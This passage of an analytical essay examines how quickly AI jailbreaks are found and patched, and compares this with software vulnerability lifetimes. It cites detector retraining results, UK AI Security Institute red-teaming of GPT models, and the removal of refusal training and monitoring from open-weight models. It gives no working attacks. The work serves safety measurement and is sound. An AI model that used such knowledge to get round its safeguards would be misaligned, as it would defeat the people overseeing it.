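When the detector started with only a week of labelled data, self-training slightly reduced the share of jailbreaks it caught, to 97.5% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Self-training also did little against new kinds of attack. When Piet and colleagues tried two automated methods absent from the data, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers. A separate monitor, which tests whether a suspicious prompt also unlocks other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%.

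Weekly retraining can therefore keep up with variations on known jailbreaks, but it may hardly change the time until a new method appears. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not know about the detector or adapt to it, so their results describe how old attacks evolve but can't show how long a determined attacker would need after each repair.

OpenAI's tests with the UK AI Security Institute come closer to that question, but they give no usable times. The institute found a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours but could not check the safeguards after they were repaired. OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cybersecurity jailbreak from its other outside testing campaigns. This shows that the patches work against those attacks, but not how long it would take to find a new one.

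The institute jailbroke GPT-5.6 in every round of testing. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak, but said the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. This could mean that the patches were narrow, the model had many separate weaknesses, or the testers improved as fast as the safeguards.

A few rounds aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. If a system had 20 equally easy-to-find flaws and finding the first took six hours on average, four perfect repairs would raise that average only to 7.5 hours. Random variation between searches would hide a change that small. OpenAI also considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model, so patching may never remove them all.

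Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, it can't patch a weakness in the copies that users run themselves, as the UK AI Security Institute points out. The time from discovery to repair therefore has no end. Users can also switch off any added monitoring and cheaply remove the model's training to refuse. Jailbreaks of these models resemble the immortal exploits that Ablon and Bogart excluded, since a jailbreak that works on a downloaded copy will keep working.

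The institute lists faster repair of universal jailbreaks among the reasons for recent progress with models that companies host themselves. But the institute's 10-minute jailbreak relied on a weakness that was already public, so publication doesn't guarantee a repair.

### How far the software comparison holds

Records of software vulnerabilities and AI jailbreaks are hard to interpret for the same reasons. In both fields, weaknesses probably differ in how easy they are to find, many searches find nothing, and nobody knows the total effort spent searching. Attackers may also keep their best discoveries secret. In either field, analysts can treat successive versions of one product as having a shared frailty.

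These lifetimes don't carry over to jailbreaks, because Ablon and Bogart timed single flaws, whereas a time-to-jailbreak ends when anyone finds any jailbreak of the chosen kind. If a program had 100 secret flaws, each with Ablon and Bogart's hazard of 0.145 per year, outsiders would expose one about every 25 days, even though each flaw would stay secret for years on average.

Misusing the software figures can also distort forecasts of attackers' behaviour. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* compares saved jailbreaks to stockpiled exploits and cites the five-year median. If a jailbreak had a five-year half-life, an attacker following the article's formula would wait about seven years before using it.

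A repair is also easier to define for software than for an AI model. A programmer can often correct the faulty code and test that the flaw is gone. A jailbreak exploits behaviour that a model learned in training, and nobody can specify exactly which inputs would trigger it. One patch may stop a single wording or a whole family of attacks, so the number of remaining flaws, N, has no obvious meaning.

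A company that hosts its own model has one advantage over software makers, because it can change the safeguards for every user at once. Software makers depend on customers to install updates, and attackers keep using known flaws against those who don't.

Software records may also be a poor guide to future flaws in software itself. Ablon and Bogart's data end in 2016, before AI models could search code for weaknesses. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol can find vulnerabilities, so flaws may now stay secret for less time.

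AI models also change much faster than the programs in these studies. Ozment and Schechter found that at least 61% of the code in the last version of OpenBSD they examined had stayed the same for 7.5 years, but Anthropic released Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after Fable 5. With replacements that frequent, researchers may never see how one model's safeguards hold up over years of attack and repair.
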